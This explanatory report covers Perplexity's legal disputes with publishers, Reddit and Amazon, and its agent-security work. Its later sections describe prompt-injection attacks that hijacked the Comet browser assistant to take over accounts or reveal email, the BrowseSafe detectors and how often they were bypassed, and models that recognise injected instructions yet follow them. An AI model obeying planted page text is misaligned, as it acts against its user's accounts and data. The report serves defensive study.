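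Retrieval uses an article differently from training, where each article slightly adjusts a model that learns from a vast number of documents. A retrieval system picks an article because it contains what the user wants to know, and a good answer may leave the user no reason to open it. The Times cites Perplexity's slogan, "skip the links", as evidence that the company sells a substitute, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). Perplexity replies that its citations are clickable and send readers to the source. Figures for how often users click would help to settle this, and would matter more than the number of links in an answer.

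Two older decisions by the appeals court for New York bear on the question and bind the Manhattan judges. In 2015 the court held that Google could scan whole books to build a search index, because it showed readers only snippets that did not replace the books. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search for and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search was useful but found that the clips deprived Fox News of revenue. On this reasoning, Perplexity could have a fair chance of defending its index and still lose over answers that replace an article.

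Much depends on how an answer is worded, because copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts. Perplexity's brief opens with this point and gives the number of bedrooms in the White House as an example of a question its users ask. Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* reports that, according to experts, news organisations challenging AI training must show that chatbots use their prose or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism. A near-verbatim answer would easily meet the first test, but a two-sentence answer giving a date and a figure probably would not.

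Publishers may also cite a 2026 ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

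The ruling has only limited bearing on Perplexity, because New York judges don't have to follow the Third Circuit and Ross copied to train its tool. The closest parallel is that both companies allegedly used a competitor's material to build a rival research service. Perplexity's position looks worse in one respect, because the newspapers allege that it shows users the newspapers' own text, while Ross's tool showed judges' opinions and not Westlaw's text.

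### Reddit posts taken from Google's results

Reddit sued Perplexity in October 2025, along with SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search engines, and two other companies. Reddit alleges that they got around Google's technical barriers to automated visitors and took Reddit posts from Google's results pages. It says that it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. If so, the post almost certainly came through Google, though the test can't show which supplier fetched it.

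On 31 July 2026 a Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. A judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling is not a finding that anyone scraped unlawfully. Stein's decision on robots.txt is of limited help to the defendants, because Reddit's complaint is about barriers meant to keep automated visitors out, and robots.txt is only a request to stay away.

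Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites public discussions and does not train foundation models on them. It accused Reddit of trying to make it pay for lawful access. Reddit says its site has always been open to people but never to bots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation*. Most recently, Perplexity dropped its attempt to use the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

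### Shopping in a user's Amazon account

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet browser's assistant, which can shop for users who are logged in to their accounts. The suit was brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out. It also objected that Comet did not label the assistant's visits as automated, since a label would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered them with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

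On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, relied on how the assistant works. The browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon. The assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win.

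Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case against Power Ventures, which had kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The same appeals court held Power Ventures liable even though its users had agreed. Smith answered that the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. He also noted that the anti-hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts read its ambiguities against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

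Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the evidence before the court. Amazon can still restrict the assistant through the terms its customers accept, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel on 18 August, according to Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. That is the latest reported ruling, and the case continues in the district court.

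The Amazon appeal decision helps Perplexity less with its answer engine. Perplexity-User, which fetches web pages, runs on the company's own servers, so the fact that decided the appeal is absent. Copyright law is also concerned with who made a copy rather than who accessed a computer.

### Paying publishers

Perplexity has offered some publishers money since July 2024. Its first programme promised them a share of advertising revenue when an answer cited their work, and its early members included Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel. Perplexity has since given up advertising, which was the programme's original source of money.

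In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription that passes 80% of its revenue to participating publishers. The company divides the money based on visits by people, citations in answers and actions by agents. It set aside an initial $42.5 million. At $4 per subscriber per month, about 885,000 people would have to subscribe for a year to generate that much. Perplexity has not published what individual publishers have received, so the payments are hard to compare with the revenue publishers say they are losing.

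In October 2025, CNN was among the first Comet Plus partners that Perplexity named. CNN says the two companies negotiated a term sheet for a licence but never reached agreement, and that Perplexity used its work anyway. Those facts could defeat a fair use defence, according to Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI*. Since a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the appeals court for New York has counted lost licence fees as market harm if a workable market for licences exists. Each time Perplexity pays a publisher, it becomes easier for the others to argue that such a market exists.

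## How Perplexity handles the safety of its models and agents

Perplexity shares responsibility for safety with the companies whose models it uses. When a subscriber picks GPT or Claude, the answer comes from a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. When Perplexity retrains a model, it may weaken the original safeguards, so it has to test the new version and add any safeguards that are missing. For example, it trained its Qwen-based model to stay within guardrails. Perplexity also has to protect the agents it builds around these models. The assistant in its Comet browser can read a user's email and shop from their accounts, so a mistake by the assistant can do more damage than a wrong answer.

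Agents face an attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document to make the agent follow them instead of its user. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore such text and also blocks live connections after the model has used a tool, as Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues report in *BrowseSafe* (2025). Perplexity benefits from the training when it buys the model, but the block is in the software around the model, so Perplexity probably has to build its own. Such training is also imperfect. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* presents Claude Opus 4.5 as a major improvement but calls the attack "far from a solved problem".

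### Safety frameworks and public commitments

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. Perplexity was not on the British government's list of those companies. In August 2025, the European Commission published its first list of signatories to the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Perplexity was not on that list either. Other companies joined later, so the first lists don't show whether Perplexity has signed since or has a framework of its own.

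There is a reasonable case against expecting such documents from Perplexity. Most of a model's knowledge that could help someone build a weapon comes from its original training, and the company that did that training is best placed to measure the danger. Perplexity's further training for search probably adds little danger. A full report by Perplexity on a model it only rents would mostly repeat the original developer's report.

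The argument is weaker for models that Perplexity retrains. Tests of DeepSeek-R1 don't show how R1-1776 behaves, and Perplexity's tests of the full-precision R1-1776 didn't show how the quantized copy in its API behaved. A model's maker also can't test an agent that another company has yet to build. A system card, in which a developer reports its safety tests of a particular system, would be more useful than a framework. Perplexity could use one to report which version it tested, which tools the agent had and what went wrong.

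### Brave's disclosure about Comet

In July 2025, the month Comet launched, researchers at the rival browser company Brave found that text hidden in a web page could redirect Comet's assistant. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request. The hidden text could then send the assistant to other sites where the user was logged in. In Brave's demonstration, a comment on Reddit let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account after the user had only asked for a summary.

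Browsers normally stop one website from reading data on another. That protection doesn't help here, because the assistant acts with the user's access and can open both sites.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed in a test on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added an update saying that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was building a similar assistant and had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, which leaves little doubt that it was real.

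In October, Brave disclosed more flaws in AI browsers, including Comet. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether the companies had fixed the flaws.

Perplexity had looked for this weakness before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a security audit Perplexity commissioned. In April 2025, the auditors got the assistant to reveal a user's private email. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the company closed these gaps before launch. Brave's discovery three months later suggests that Perplexity had blocked particular attacks without fixing the general weakness.

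That weakness comes from how language models process text. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text. Markers label each part, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority. But nothing inside the model enforces that ranking, so a well-worded instruction in a page can still override the user's request.

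### The first BrowseSafe detector

In November 2025, Perplexity and researchers at Purdue University published BrowseSafe, a system that checks outside content, including web pages, emails and calendar entries, for prompt injections before an agent reads it. The detector reads the raw content rather than a model's summary, which an injection could already have influenced. If it finds an attack, the system replaces the content with a notice, and the agent can change its plan and tell the user.

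The system splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if the detector flags any one of them. This makes an injection harder to hide in a long document, but it also causes more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it would block about 10% of harmless pages that have ten pieces (1 − 0.99^10).

Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on 11,039 sample pages and tested it on another 3,680. They wrote the attacks and placed them in pages modelled on those that Perplexity's agent had read. They also gave harmless pages features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so that the detector could not succeed by flagging everything hidden. The detector caught 84.1% of the attacks.

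BrowseSafe's F1 score was 90.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 86.3, and models in its family took 23 to 36 seconds a page. BrowseSafe took less than one second, which matters for an agent that may read dozens of pages during a task. The team concedes that most of the other models would do at least as well if trained on the same data.

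The detector's F1 score fell from 90.5 to 78.8 when injections appeared in parts of a page that its training had not covered. Because attackers can choose where to put the text, this result may better indicate how the detector would perform against a determined attack than the headline score does. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that the security company Lasso later got past the detector 36% of the time.

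### Advice to the US standards agency

In March 2026, Perplexity published its reply to a request for information on agent security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Li and colleagues argue that no single defence is enough. They recommend screening inputs with detectors, training models to resist instructions from untrusted text, and running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach.

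Li and colleagues also want a last layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model writes. Such code might limit how often an agent can make payments or delete files. If an injection led the agent to attempt a hundred payments, the code would block those over the limit. They consider this the most mature kind of defence.

Fixed rules are also limited because the people who write them can't foresee every legitimate request. An agent can ask the user to confirm risky actions, but people who see too many of these requests start approving them without reading them. Li and colleagues suggest asking only when the estimated risk passes a level the user has chosen. Their paper advises the whole industry and does not list which of these controls Comet uses. In May, NIST published an analysis of the replies, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites.

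Vardanyan (2025) takes a harder line in *Building Browser Agents*, arguing that detectors lower the chance of a successful attack without removing it, and that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account. He would replace general-purpose browser agents with specialised tools whose limits are set in code. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, so he is not neutral, but the Comet disclosure supports his concern. His solution would give up much of what Perplexity is selling, an assistant that can work on almost any website. Perplexity values Comet's ability to act inside customers' accounts enough to be defending it in court against Amazon.

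### BrowseSafe++ and its paired pages

In October 2026, Perplexity and its academic partners released a much larger dataset of 38,675 pairs of web pages, described in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Of these pairs, 32,187 contain injections that Perplexity's browser agent came across on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 reuse attacks from the first BrowseSafe. To protect people's privacy, the team had a language model rewrite the page around each injection, but kept the injection's wording.

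Each attacked page has a clean twin, the same page without the injection. Because the twins share a topic and layout, a detector can only tell them apart by the injection itself. If most attacked pages came from forums and most clean ones from news sites, a detector could score well by learning to recognise forums, and would then raise false alarms on harmless forum threads.

The team used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters, and a second version that reads screenshots. The detector gives a page *x* a score *f*(*x*), which is higher the more the page looks like an attack. For an attacked page *x*⁺ and its twin *x*⁻, training tries to minimise this loss:

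*L* = ½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

The part in square brackets trains the detector to label pages as attacked (1) or clean (0). BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong label. The last part trains the detector to score the attacked page above its twin. Softplus(*z*) is ln(1 + e^*z*), a smooth penalty that shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows. The margin *m* sets how large a gap the training aims for, and λ sets how much the ranking counts. For the text detector, *m* is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

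A detector that scores pages only by topic must give both twins the same score, so its loss can't fall below about 1.42. Giving the attacked page a score of 2 and the clean page −2 lowers the loss to about 0.15. The classification part of the loss already rewards separating the twins, and the ranking part rewards it further.

### Why most alarms would be false

On HTML web pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 score of 98.29 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, scored 91.55 and wrongly flagged 14.32%. They caught about 98% and 97% of attacks respectively, so most of the difference in score came from false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

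Half of the pages in this test contained attacks. The share on the real web is presumably far smaller, so even with a low false-positive rate, most alarms would be false. Li and colleagues had warned NIST about this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical 100,000 pages, 100 of which contain an attack. It also includes BrowseSafe-Guard's results on Markdown, a simpler text format that some agents read instead of HTML.

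| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | about 98 | about 1,350 | about 7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | about 94 | about 7,390 | about 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 91.55 | 14.32% | about 97 | about 14,300 | about 0.7% |

Perplexity's data suggest that the example is realistic. The classifier in its deployed agent flagged about 603,000 pages over the year. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched a list of suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on the rest. The models confirmed injections in only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged contained injections, by the models' judgement.

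False alarms make the agent less useful to users, because the system withholds pages that the agent needs. When the team put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent reading Markdown, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. With a stricter setting, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also favours BrowseSafe-Guard. The team trained its detector on 29,500 pairs and tested it on 9,175 more from the same collection, while GPT-6 Astra had only written instructions. The collection also began with pages that the deployed classifier or the text patterns had flagged, so an injection that both missed could never enter the test. Attackers also keep changing their methods, and the team counted 133 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal in the first nine months of 2026. Because each live injection has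 a date, researchers could train a detector on the older ones and test it on the newer ones to better estimate how long it stays useful.

### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests, one asking whether the page contained an attack and the other setting a task that used the page. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%.

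This is probably because the model is told to look for an attack in the first test, whereas in the second it is reading the page to work out what to do next, and nothing makes it check for an attack first. The experiment may exaggerate the practical danger, because the team told the agents not to pause for confirmation and counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone specified only in the injection. But it still supports Perplexity's decision to use a separate detector, which can remove a page before the agent reads it.

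That protection depends on the detector catching the attack. Injections adapted to the target succeeded 78.79% of the time on average across seven agents, and adding BrowseSafe-Guard to one of them lowered the attack success rate against it only from 93.55% to 84.18%. A payment limit written in ordinary code would still apply if such an attack got through.
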